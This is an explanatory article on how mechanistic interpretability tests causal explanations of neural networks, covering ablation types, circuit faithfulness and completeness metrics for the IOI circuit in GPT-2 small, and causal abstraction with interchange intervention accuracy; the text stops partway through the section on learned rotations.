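# Operational definitions of causal explanation in neural networks, and what it means when interpretability metrics agree or disagree

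## How a neural network is explained by intervening on it

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training tunes until the function performs some task well. Nobody writes down the method the trained network uses. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to recover that method by identifying which parts of the network produce a given behaviour and which algorithm they carry out. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes the field as being in a strange position for a science, because researchers know every weight exactly, can repeat any run perfectly and can alter any number inside it, yet still do not understand the system.

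It is easier to propose an explanation of a neural network than to tell whether it is correct or merely sounds right. Researchers mostly check explanations by experiment, changing something inside the network and observing what happens to the output. Several such tests now exist, with different rules, and the same explanation can pass one and fail another.

### The network as a graph of computations

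*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) treats a network as a graph. Each node is a component, and each edge carries one component's output to another. A component's activation is the value it computes on a particular input, which is a single number for a single neuron and a list of numbers (a vector) for a larger component. Researchers choose how finely to divide the network, and may take whole layers or individual neurons as nodes.

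Most of the networks in this field are transformers, the design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, as a candidate for the next position. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities. In between, each position in the text has a running vector, the residual stream, to which two sorts of component add their results. Attention heads move information from one position to another. MLP layers (short for multi-layer perceptron) transform the vector at each position separately. Slightly simplified, the survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, gives the stream after each layer as

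new stream = old stream + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP layer.

The final vector is therefore the sum of the encoded input and everything that the heads and MLP layers added, so it makes sense to ask what one head contributes. A head's contribution includes more than the size of its own term, because later components take the altered stream as input, which changes what they add.

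### The indirect object identification task

Much of this research uses the same test case, indirect object identification (IOI), in which a language model has to continue a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right next word is "Mary", the indirect object, and the obvious wrong answer is "John", the subject. Wang and colleagues built such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and used them to study GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. They chose the task partly because a simple algorithm solves it: find the names, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

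The main score is the logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the wrong one. A value above zero means the model gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John", and each additional point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The mean over 100,000 sentences was 3.56. In a single sentence, a difference of that size makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The correct name was the more probable of the two in 99.3% of the sentences, but its mean probability was only 49% because the model also assigns probability to other words.

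*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), an audit of the same model, reports 79.7% accuracy on IOI. This probably does not contradict the 99.3% figure, which comes from comparing two names and ignoring the rest of the vocabulary. The audit presumably scores the model's next word, so any third word would count as a failure. The two sets of sentences may also differ.

### Interventions and ablations

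An intervention replaces an activation during a run and lets the network compute everything after it as usual. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) gives an example in which a small network for a true-or-false problem receives the input (0, 1). Its two hidden values are −0.34 and 0.94, and its output is −1.2, which means "false" because it is negative. Changing the first hidden value to 1.34, while keeping the input and weights the same, raises the output to 0.48 and changes the answer to "true".

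In an interchange intervention, the forced value comes from another run of the network. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) gives a formal definition. The researcher runs the network on a source input and records the activation of interest, then runs it on a base input and replaces that activation with the recorded value. For IOI, the base could be the sentence above, and the source could be the same sentence with "Mary gave" instead of "John gave", so that the right answer becomes "John". If copying one head's activation from source to base lowers the logit difference, that head carries some information about who is giving and who is receiving.

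The components that a swap can detect depend on how the two inputs differ. In *How to use and interpret activation patching* (patching is another name for copying activations between runs), Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) discuss several ways to vary the input for IOI. Exchanging the roles of the two people exposes components that track which name, in which place, is the indirect object. Replacing all the names exposes more components. Neither change exposes components that handle what both sentences share, such as the fact that the next word should be a name.

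Ablation is an intervention meant to remove the information a component supplies. Zero ablation sets the component's activation to zero. Wang and colleagues got noisy results from it and consider zero an arbitrary value, since later components may depend on the component's average output as a constant offset, which zero ablation also removes. Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over a reference set of inputs. This removes whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant, so the choice of set matters. Every IOI sentence repeats one of its names, so an average over IOI sentences would preserve the information that a name is repeated, which is a good part of the solution. Wang and colleagues instead averaged over sentences from the same templates with three unrelated names.

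Resample ablation replaces the component's activation with its activation from another input. This is mechanically the same as an interchange intervention, but it is used to remove the component. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer it to the other two, partly because values produced by the network itself tend to leave the network in a more normal state than artificial values do.

### Information that is present but unused

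Researchers can study a network's activations without changing them, which takes less work than intervening. They usually do this with a probe, a small model trained to predict some property of the input from the activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about that property, but not that the network uses it.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) uses a network that adds three numbers, i, j and k, to show that a probe can find information that has no effect on the output. The network's three hidden units hold i + j, i + j + k and k. Their output weights are 0, 1 and 0, so only the second unit affects the output. For inputs 1, 3 and 5, the hidden values are 4, 9 and 5, and the output is 9. A probe recovers i + j from the first unit without error, but changing that unit's value from 4 to 400 leaves the output at 9.

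Trained networks show the same split. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a vision transformer, which processes an image as a grid of patches, to count up to ten shapes. In the final layers, their probes recovered the count from the patches that contained objects with over 90% accuracy, yet swapping those patches' activations between images did not change the network's answer. In the middle layers, the probes did much worse, but copying a single object's activation from an image with two objects into an image with one changed the answer from 1 to 2. The pattern held over 20 pairs of images. Because the experiment used one network and synthetic images, it shows that the split can occur but gives little evidence of how often it does.

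*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough measure of the gap in a larger language model, Google's Gemma-2-9B. It takes a probe for truthfulness and uses a separate tool, a sparse autoencoder, to break the model's activations down into recurring patterns called features. Removing features that both weighed heavily in the probe and strongly influenced the model's output flipped its true-or-false answer in up to 27% of cases. Removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped it in 6%, and removing random features in 1%. On statements not used to select the features, the first two figures were much closer, at 12.2% and 8.5%. The order of the three groups therefore seems more reliable than the size of the differences between them.

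A component may normally contribute to the output even if knocking it out changes nothing, because another component may compensate. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found attention heads that copy the correct name to the output only after researchers knock out the heads that normally do so.

### What an operational definition has to fix

The claim "This head causes the model to answer Mary" can be checked only once an operational definition states a procedure and the result that counts as passing. Mineralogists, for example, define one mineral as harder than another if the first scratches the second. For a causal explanation of a neural network, the researcher has to specify five things.

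| To be fixed | Choice of Wang and colleagues for IOI | Another possible choice |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Scoring the indirect object above the subject | Ranking the indirect object first among all words |
| Inputs | Sentences from 15 templates | A single sentence, or ordinary text |
| Form of the explanation | A set of attention heads and their connections | An algorithm with named variables |
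| Permitted interventions | Mean ablation over sentences with three unrelated names | Zero ablation or resample ablation |
| Comparison | Mean logit difference, with and without the intervention | KL divergence, or accuracy |

In practice, a behaviour is often defined by the inputs used to test it. Barez and colleagues, for example, represent a behaviour by a set of prompts, so their test results apply to prompts of that sort. Results from 15 templates do not yet show that a finding holds for English in general. The form of the explanation also matters because it determines which tests are possible. A circuit is a part of the graph, so researchers can run it while ablating everything outside it. An algorithm has no heads to ablate, so they instead test whether it responds to interventions as the network does, a relation known as causal abstraction.

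The comparison needs a score and a pass mark. Heimersheim and Nanda consider it more impressive to recover 80% of a model's performance with 1% of its components than 90% with 10%, but a single pass mark of 85% of performance would accept only the second result.

The main alternative to logit difference as a score is KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, which uses the whole output. It is the sum over all tokens t of P(t) × log(P(t)/Q(t)), where P(t) is the probability that the intact network gives to token t and Q(t) is the probability after the intervention. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. In GPT-2 small, a few heads lower the correct name's score, so an explanation that omits them can reach a higher logit difference than the whole network and score better than an exact match would. KL divergence counts this excess as an error, but it also counts changes unrelated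 to the task. Logit difference can also mislead when an intervention simply damages the model, because the damage may lower the wrong name's score and look like an improvement.

### Disagreement between explanations, metrics and definitions

One way two studies of the same network can conflict is by giving different explanations. For example, they may list different heads for IOI. Because some heads duplicate the work of others, both lists might pass the same test at the same pass mark. The test then doesn't single out one explanation, and scoring the lists more precisely may not help.

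Metrics can disagree even when the explanation and the interventions stay fixed and only the calculation applied to the output changes. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), Zhang and Nanda patched the MLP layers of GPT-2 XL to find where it recalls facts. The last token of the subject's name stood out strongly when they measured probability, with a ratio of 4.33, but the ratio was only 1.22 when they measured logit difference. Such gaps arise partly because probability does not rise in step with the logits. Heimersheim and Nanda note that a component that adds two points to a logit may raise the probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability. They advise computing several metrics and treating agreement among them as stronger evidence than any one alone. Where the metrics conflict, they trust logit difference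 most, based on their experience and on how transformers add up their components' outputs.

A disagreement between definitions is more fundamental, because their tests check different things. One explanation of the adding network is that it stores i + j in the first unit and k in the third, then adds the two. This explanation gives the right output for every input, so it has what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call behavioural faithfulness. They also require explanatory faithfulness, a match between the steps of the explanation and the values inside the network. A check of only the two units named in the explanation would find that match too, since they hold 4 and 5 when the inputs are 1, 3 and 5. But an interchange intervention contradicts the explanation. If we run the network on 1, 3 and 5 but replace the first unit's value with 9, its value from a run on 4, 5 and 6, the explanation predicts an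 output of 9 + 5 = 14, while the network still returns 9, the sum of the original inputs.

Two definitions that both rely on interventions can also disagree about what belongs to an explanation. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a component C that is active only if A and B are both active. Restoring A alone on an input where the behaviour is absent does not bring the behaviour back, because B is still inactive. Corrupting A alone on an input where the behaviour is present breaks it. A therefore belongs to the explanation if belonging means being necessary to maintain the behaviour, but not if it means being sufficient to restore it. If C needed only one of A and B, the results would be reversed.

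## Explanation as a circuit that suffices when the rest is replaced

The trouble with A and B comes from testing one component at a time. Researchers can instead test a whole set together. Under a common definition, a circuit explains a behaviour if the network still produces the behaviour after researchers ablate everything outside the circuit. The circuit's components still need inputs from the components outside it, so researchers have to choose replacement values, and that choice is part of the definition.

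The circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed for IOI contains 26 of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small. The circuit includes each head only at certain positions in the sentence, so it covers 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a position. Its three main groups match the steps of the simple algorithm. Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has occurred before and pass on where it occurred. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) use that signal to turn the attention of later heads away from "John". Name mover heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

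In the test, Wang and colleagues replaced the other heads' outputs with their averages but left every MLP layer running. The test therefore shows that these heads suffice if all the MLP layers are present. This condition matters because the network can't do the task when every MLP layer after the first is knocked out.

### The share of the logit difference recovered

Let M be the whole network, C the circuit run in this way, and F the mean logit difference over the test sentences. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, give the score for the IOI circuit as

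share recovered = 100% × F(C) / F(M).

F(M) is 3.56 and F(C) is 0.46 lower, so the circuit recovers 3.10 / 3.56, or 87%, which is a measure of its faithfulness. A negative percentage means that the circuit scores the wrong name higher, and one above 100% means that it separates the names by more than the whole network does. But Wang and colleagues define faithfulness through the distance |F(M) − F(C)|, so a circuit that exceeds F(M) by 0.46 is rated the same as one that falls short by 0.46. The difference between these measures matters for *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), in which a circuit of 189 attention heads does better alone than the intact model.

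The result also depends on whether we average before or after dividing. Suppose the network's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the network's gives 2 / 2.5, or 80%. Dividing for each sentence first gives 50% and 200%, which average to 125%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages.

Either average can hide disagreement on individual sentences. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, propose an equivalence test, which checks whether the circuit and the network are about equally likely to outscore each other on a random input. The test is very strict about small differences that always go in the same direction. A circuit that scored 0.01 below the network on every IOI sentence would recover 99.7% of the logit difference but still fail, because the network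 would outscore it every time. Yet the test is lax about large differences that balance out, so a circuit that scored three points too high on half the sentences and three points too low on the other half would pass, while also recovering 100% of the logit difference. Detecting those errors requires measuring the distance between circuit and network on each sentence before averaging, which is one of the faithfulness metrics that Shi and colleagues allow.

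### Completeness and minimality

A faithful circuit may leave out half of what the network uses. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a network that runs two identical circuits, C1 and C2, side by side and succeeds if either of them does. C1 alone is perfectly faithful. They therefore add a criterion of completeness, which requires circuit and network to stay similar when both lose the same components. For every subset K of the circuit, the incompleteness score

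|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. If the proposed circuit is C1 and K is all of C1, nothing remains of the circuit, while the network still works through C2. The score is then large and exposes the omission.

The criterion was prompted by an unexpected result in the IOI work. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name mover heads, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They added the eight strongest of these backup heads to the circuit and then looked for further omissions. A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so they could test only a sample. Random subsets and whole groups of heads gave small incompleteness scores, but a search that built K step by step to maximize the score reached 3.09, or 87% of the network's full logit difference. The circuit therefore fails the criterion as stated, although the subsets found by this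 search mixed heads from several groups and were hard to interpret.

They also scored a simpler circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that lower the correct name's score. It was more faithful than the full circuit, with a distance from the network of only 0.1 against 0.46. But testing random subsets and whole groups of heads was enough to show that the simpler circuit was incomplete, even though anyone choosing by faithfulness alone would have picked it.

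Minimality is the requirement that a circuit contain nothing superfluous. In the version of Wang and colleagues, every component v needs some set K of other circuit components for which

|F(C without K) − F(C without K and v)|

is large. K is there because of duplicates. In the network with two identical circuits, no part of C1 makes a difference while C2 is intact, but every part does once C2 is gone. For each head in the IOI circuit, they found a K that gave it an effect of at least 1% of the original logit difference, which is a low bar. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* points out that this criterion is weaker than requiring each head to be necessary in the intact network. In the circuit described there, no single head of the two main types is.

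Shi and colleagues test minimality without the conditional step. They add to the circuit a random path that they assume is irrelevant, and measure how much the score changes when they remove an edge of that path. An edge of the original circuit counts as unnecessary if removing it changes the score no more than removing the random path's edge does. This test would therefore reject exact duplicates, which the test of Wang and colleagues accepts. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) defines minimality as the fraction of the network's edges that the circuit uses.

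The meaning of "completeness" has also changed. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, follow later work that measures it by the damage done when the circuit is removed from the network, partly because sampling subsets is unreliable. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* uses the word the same way. This checks only one subset, K = C, which leaves nothing of the circuit, so the network without it should fail too.

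Testing only the removal of the whole circuit can miss an omission that the full criterion would detect. Suppose a circuit includes a name mover and an early head that both the name mover and its backup depend on, but omits the backup. Removing the whole circuit removes the early head, which disables the backup too, so the circuit passes. Removing just the name mover reveals the omission, because the circuit fails while the network still works using the backup.

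### The effect of a single component

Causal mediation analysis measures how much of an input's influence on the output passes through a particular component, the mediator. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) applied it to gender bias in language models, with single neurons and attention heads as mediators. The study edited gender information in the input and split the resulting change in bias into two effects. The indirect effect is the change when the input stays the same but the mediator takes the value it would have under the edited input. The direct effect is the part that reaches the output without passing through the mediator.

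Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, write out both directions in which one can run such an experiment. Let a be a normal prompt and a′ an altered one, and let Y(a, S(a′)) be the output score on a when the components S take their values from a′. Then

loss from replacing S = Y(a, S(a)) − Y(a, S(a′)),

gain from restoring S = Y(a′, S(a)) − Y(a′, S(a′)).

They treat the loss as a measure of necessity and the gain as a measure of sufficiency. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the loss the "natural indirect effect", but note that the term refers to the gain in the original statistical definition, which the gender bias study follows.

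Restoring a component is a different test from running a circuit alone, as an invented example from Heimersheim and Nanda shows. A network completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" by using an attention head to copy "Nobel" to the position of "Peace" and a later neuron to combine the two words and raise the score of "Prize". If the input is random words, restoring only the neuron's value from the normal run brings "Prize" back, because that value already includes the information the head copied. But a circuit containing only the neuron would not be faithful, because with the head ablated, the neuron computes its value from an input that lacks "Nobel".

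"Sufficient" can therefore mean two things, and Barez and colleagues use both. In their evaluation framework, they replace everything outside the component, while in their mathematical appendix they restore the component in an altered run. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) swaps activations between paired sentences instead of measuring faithfulness, on the grounds that what lies outside the circuit is hard to define, especially when the candidate is a single component.

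### Why necessity and sufficiency come apart

In their evaluation framework, Barez and colleagues define necessity as the share of performance lost when S is ablated, and sufficiency as the share kept when everything except S is ablated. For example, if two signals, A and B, each have a value of 3 and ablation sets a signal to zero, A's necessity and sufficiency scores depend on how the network combines the signals.

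| Output | A and B intact | A removed | Only A left | Necessity of A | Sufficiency of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The larger of A and B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0% | 100% |
| The smaller of A and B | 3 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| A + B | 6 | 3 | 3 | 50% | 50% |

When the output is the larger of the two signals, either component alone is enough, so removing just one changes nothing. Removing both causes the full 3-point drop. Adding up the single-component effects would give zero and miss the pair's entire effect.

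Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, connects this to overdetermination, a standard problem in the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, both rocks hit it at the same moment, and it shatters. Either rock alone would have shattered it, so if a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened, neither rock was a cause. Mueller argues that the same thing happens when two neurons raise the activation of a third that is close to its maximum. Ablating just one of the two makes little difference, so a search that tests components one at a time misses both.

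In a related case, preemption, Suzy's rock shatters the bottle first, and Billy's would have shattered it only if hers had missed. The backup heads for IOI are like Billy's rock. Mueller expects a search to find the primary component and miss the backup. That assumes the backup compensates only in part, because if it compensated fully, ablating the primary component would change nothing either. Compensation does seem to be partial. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which backups compensated for about 70% of the loss, and they consider the remaining 30% large enough to notice.

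The ranking of components can still be wrong. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues scored the IOI heads by the loss from replacing them, the name movers scored 0.14 and their backups 0.74. When they held later components at their normal values to prevent them from compensating, the name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

It is less clear how often networks contain true overdetermination. Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated it in a large language model, and that effects with several causes are usually additive, as in the bottom row of the table. Each cause then has a measurable effect of its own. Mueller still rejects the reply that missing a few components is acceptable, because networks may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, and a search would then keep missing the same kinds. Since testing every combination is not feasible, Mueller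 recommends activating a component where it is normally inactive as well as ablating it, and counting it as a cause if either intervention has an effect.

Chen and colleagues apply the distinction to whole circuits, which they treat as built from OR, AND and ADDER gates, their names for the three ways of combining signals. The smallest faithful circuit needs every edge into each AND or ADDER gate but only one edge into each OR gate. The smallest circuit whose removal destroys the behaviour needs every edge into each OR or ADDER gate but only one edge into each AND gate.

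In their toy network, the output adds the result of an AND gate with inputs A1 and A2 to the result of an OR gate with inputs A3 and A4. Keeping A1, A2 and A3 preserves the output, while removing A1, A3 and A4 destroys it. Neither set is unique, since A4 could replace A3 in the first and A2 could replace A1 in the second. Real components rarely behave this cleanly, but the two tests also select different sets in practice. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), the circuits that suffice are often large, yet ablating only the 20 top-ranked edges nearly eliminates the behaviour.

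### Six choices in a circuit test

An instruction to ablate everything outside the circuit still leaves much open. Miller and colleagues list six choices that a researcher has to make.

| Choice | Main options | Wang and colleagues' test of the IOI circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Heads and MLP layers; a head's separate inputs; neurons; sparse features | Heads |
| Type of component | Nodes, edges, or whole paths from input to output | Nodes |
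| Replacement value | Zero, mean, resampled activation, or noise | Mean |
| Token positions | All positions, or only those the circuit specifies | Specified positions |
| Direction | Destroy the normal signal, or restore it in an altered run | Destroy |
| Set | The circuit, or its complement (everything else) | Complement |

The options that Miller and colleagues list allow 384 combinations, though some make little sense. They compared the methods of seven published studies and found that no two made the same six choices. The output metric is a further choice.

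Every component reads from the residual stream, so we can draw the network as a graph with an edge from each component to every later one. Ablating a node changes what all later components receive from it, while ablating an edge changes this for only one of them. If an explanation names particular connections, a test on nodes is too lenient, because it leaves in place connections between the circuit's heads that the explanation does not include. Miller and colleagues therefore recommend ablating edges when a circuit is defined by its edges. Tests on whole paths are even more specific, but the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

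The expected result depends on both the direction of the intervention and the set it is applied to. On a normal input, ablating the circuit should destroy the behaviour and ablating the complement should preserve it. On an altered input, restoring the circuit's normal activations should bring the behaviour back, and restoring those of the complement should not. Miller and colleagues point out that ablating the complement and restoring the circuit are not equivalent tests, although the behaviour should be present in both. Ablating the complement confines the normal signal to the circuit, but restoring the circuit in an altered run also lets the signal travel through edges outside the circuit.

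### One circuit scored at 40% and at 100%

The replacement value can change whether a circuit counts as sufficient, even in a network simple enough to calculate by hand. Suppose the logit difference on a sentence is 5, with 2 points from a part whose output varies with the input and 3 from a part whose output is the same for every input. The proposed circuit contains only the varying part.

Zero ablation removes the constant part, which leaves a logit difference of 2 out of 5, so the circuit recovers 40%. Mean ablation replaces the constant part with its average, which is 3, so the logit difference stays at 5 and the circuit recovers 100%. Resample ablation gives the same result as mean ablation because the constant part is 3 on every input.

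Both numbers are correct. The 40% is the share of the score that the circuit produces when everything else contributes nothing. The 100% has a narrower meaning. It is the share of the original score that remains when the network keeps whatever is the same across all the reference inputs and only the circuit can respond to the particular input.

The narrower question has a catch. Suppose the varying part averages zero over the reference inputs. A circuit with nothing in it would then score 3 / 5, or 60%, under mean ablation. Vaidyanathan and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the score of the fully ablated network, F(∅), from both parts of the fraction:

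faithfulness = (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅)).

The circuit with the varying part now scores (5 − 3) / (5 − 3), or 100%, and the empty circuit scores 0%. For IOI the correction is probably small, because an average over sentences with three random names should favour neither of the two names being compared.

Miller and colleagues found the same split in a tiny transformer whose algorithm was known in advance because it was compiled from a program. At each position, the model outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". This calculation requires an attention head to receive the characters' positions along an edge from the input. Positions are the same for every text of a given length, so resample ablation replaces them with identical ones, and the edge appears unnecessary. Zero ablation deletes the positions, which makes the edge essential.

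*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) used the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer when scoring three automatic search methods that relied on resample ablation, and none recovered it fully. Miller and colleagues adapted the two node-based methods to work on edges, as the third already did. When they scored all three against the resample-ablation circuit, each recovered it perfectly.

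Apart from any distortion it causes, the replacement value determines which task the circuit has to perform. Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation to researchers who want their IOI circuit to include whatever makes the network produce a name at all. They recommend mean ablation to researchers who only want to know how the network picks the right name.

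## Explanation as an algorithm that responds to the same interventions

The IOI circuit's score of 87% does not depend on what Wang and colleagues claim its heads do. If they had swapped the descriptions of the duplicate token heads and the name mover heads, the test would have run the same heads and produced the same score. They supported the descriptions with other experiments. To test such descriptions directly, researchers need an explanation that states what each part computes, and an intervention whose result would differ if the statement were wrong.

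Causal abstraction meets both needs by treating the explanation as an algorithm with named variables. Matching changes to the algorithm and the network must have matching effects. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) classifies this as a "what-then-where" strategy, because the researcher first proposes an algorithm and then looks for the parts of the network that correspond to its variables.

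### The network, the algorithm and the map between them

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2023) describes both the network and the algorithm as causal models. A causal model consists of variables, the values each can take, and a rule for computing each variable from the others. In the network, the variables are activations and the weights determine the rules. In the algorithm, a variable might be "the sum of the first two numbers". Let L (for low-level) be the network and H (for high-level) the algorithm.

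An alignment map connects the algorithm to the network. It assigns a group of network components to each variable of the algorithm, with no component in more than one group, and ignores any components left over. For each group, it includes a function that translates the group's activations into a value of the corresponding variable.

The translation usually throws away detail. In an example network from *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025), one part checks whether two inputs, x1 and x2, are equal. One hidden unit computes x1 − x2 and another computes x2 − x1, and each outputs zero if its result is negative. The algorithm has a single true-or-false variable for "x1 equals x2". The translation function returns "true" when the two units hold the same value, which happens only when both are zero. The variable therefore doesn't record which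 input was larger when they differ.

Let τ be the translation of the network's whole state, i an intervention on the network, and ω(i) the matching intervention on the algorithm. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network under this map if

τ(L run with i) = H run with ω(i)

for every intervention i that has a translation. On the left, we intervene in the network, run it and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention first and then run the algorithm with it. The two sides have to agree on every variable of the algorithm, including the intermediate ones. Setting the input counts as an intervention too, so the algorithm must also reproduce the network's ordinary behaviour.

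### Adding three numbers

Stanford AI Lab introduces the idea with an algorithm that adds i, j and k by computing S = i + j, storing k in a separate variable w, and outputting S + w.

Suppose a network's hidden units compute h1 = 2(i + j), h2 = i − j and h3 = k, and its output is h1/2 + h3. The alignment map halves h1 to get S, takes w directly from h3, and ignores h2. We can then run the network on the base input (1, 3, 5) and replace h1 with its value from the source input (4, 5, 6).

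| Run | h1 | h2 | h3 | Network's output | S | w | Algorithm's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: 1, 3, 5 | 8 | −2 | 5 | 9 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Source: 4, 5, 6 | 18 | −1 | 6 | 15 | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| Base, with h1 and S from the source | 18 | −2 | 5 | 14 | 9 | 5 | 14 |

If we intervene first, we run the network with h1 set to 18, get 14, and translate its state into S = 9 and w = 5. If we translate first, "set h1 to 18" becomes "set S to 9", and running the algorithm on 1, 3 and 5 with that change also gives S = 9, w = 5 and an output of 14. The adding network described earlier fails this test because its first unit has no effect on the output.

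One successful swap is only one piece of evidence. A rival algorithm that adds j and k first also gives the right sum for every input. If h1 stored j + k, its value from the source would represent 11, and the output after the swap would be 1 + 11 = 12. The network's output was 14, so h1 does not store j + k. But if the source had been 2, 5 and 6, both algorithms would have predicted 12, and the swap would not have distinguished between them.

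The condition therefore has to hold for every combination of inputs. Geiger and colleagues verified this by computer for a small network whose input is two pairs of shapes, each shape being one of three kinds. The answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The algorithm has one intermediate variable for each pair, which records whether the two shapes are the same. There are 3⁴ = 81 inputs, so there are 81² = 6,561 ways to choose a base and a source when swapping one of the variables. Swapping both, each from its own source, gives 81³ = 531,441 combinations. The network matched the algorithm every time, as expected, because they had set its weights by hand to implement it.

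Once researchers have decided which components go with which variable, they can derive the translation functions by mapping each activation that occurs on some input to the value the variable takes on the same input. Geiger and colleagues point out that this can fail. For example, the claim that h1 stores i alone fails because the inputs 1, 3, 5 and 2, 2, 5 both give h1 = 8, and no function can translate 8 into both i = 1 and i = 2. The method also leaves activations that never occur on any input without a translation, so it can only test swaps between values that the network produces.

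### Three tests that check less than the full condition

A trained network usually has far too many possible inputs to try every combination, and nobody knows in advance how the network encodes its intermediate results. Researchers therefore use tests that are easier to run.

| Test | What it compares | Permitted interventions | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interchange intervention accuracy | Final outputs of network and algorithm | Matching swaps in both, with values from other inputs | A few network runs per swap |
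| Causal scrubbing | The network's average performance before and after | Swaps in the network that leave the algorithm's variables unchanged | Can grow exponentially with the size of the explanation |
| Locally consistent abstraction | The result of each computational step, including intermediate values | Changes to the inputs of a single step | Grows in proportion to the number of steps, plus the cost of learning the map |

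### Interchange intervention accuracy

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. For swaps of one variable X, with N possible inputs,

IIA = (1/N²) × Σ [output of L on b with X's components from s = output of H on b with X from s].

The sum runs over every base input b and source input s. The square bracket is 1 if the outputs match after translation and 0 otherwise. Translation is needed because a network might, for example, express "true" as any positive number.

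If the base and the source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing, and IIA is the share of inputs on which the network and the algorithm agree. Otherwise, IIA and accuracy can differ widely. The earlier adding network, with the idle first unit, gets every sum right, so its accuracy is 100%. But if we swap that unit, the output matches the algorithm's only when i + j is the same for the base and the source. With digits from 0 to 9 as inputs, that occurs in 6.7% of pairs of base and source, so the network's IIA is 6.7%.

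IIA compares only outputs, so researchers don't have to translate the network's intermediate values, but it may miss errors in the explanation that don't affect the output. Early versions of the test also changed only one variable at a time, which let some wrong explanations pass. Newer versions can change several variables at once and take each value from a different source.

Each swap requires one run for each source and another for the altered base. This takes little compute, but the number of possible swaps grows quickly. With 1,000 inputs and two variables swapped together, there are a billion combinations, so researchers test a sample.

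Geiger and colleagues show that IIA is one of many possible measures of how closely the condition holds. Any such measure needs a way to score how far apart two results are, a probability for each intervention, and a rule for combining the scores. IIA scores each pair of results as a match or a mismatch and takes the average. A stricter measure would take the largest error instead, so a single swap with mismatched results could make an explanation with an IIA of 99.9% fail.

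### Learning where a variable is stored

To measure IIA, researchers need to know which components to swap. The Stanford AI Lab calls the number of candidates "astronomically large", since any set of units could correspond to a variable. Its researchers used probes, among other methods, to find promising candidates.

The variable may not be stored in separate units at all. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* shows this with its true-or-false network, which returns "true" only if both of its inputs, x1 and x2, are 1. The hidden units mix the inputs by rotating them through 20 degrees:

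h1 = 0.94 × x1 − 0.34 × x2,

h2 = 0.34 × x1 + 0.94 × x2.

The output is h1 + h2 − 1.8, and a positive number means "true". Suppose we claim that h1 stores x1, and take (0, 1) as the base input and (1, 1) as the source. In the algorithm, replacing the base's x1 with the source's changes the answer to "true". But in the network, replacing the base's h1 with the source's gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which is still "false".

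The swap works if we first undo the rotation. Rotating the hidden values back by 20 degrees gives two coordinates equal to exactly x1 and x2. We replace the base's first coordinate with the source's, rotate the result forward again, and let the network continue. The hidden values are now 0.60 and 1.28, and the output is 0.08, which means "true". The algorithm was right about the network, but we had looked for x1 in a single unit when it was spread across both.

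In general, let R be the rotation that separates the variables, P the operation that keeps only the coordinates assigned to variable X, and Q the operation that keeps the rest. The new hidden state is then

h = R⁻¹(P R h(source) + Q R h(base)),

where R⁻¹ is the reverse rotation.

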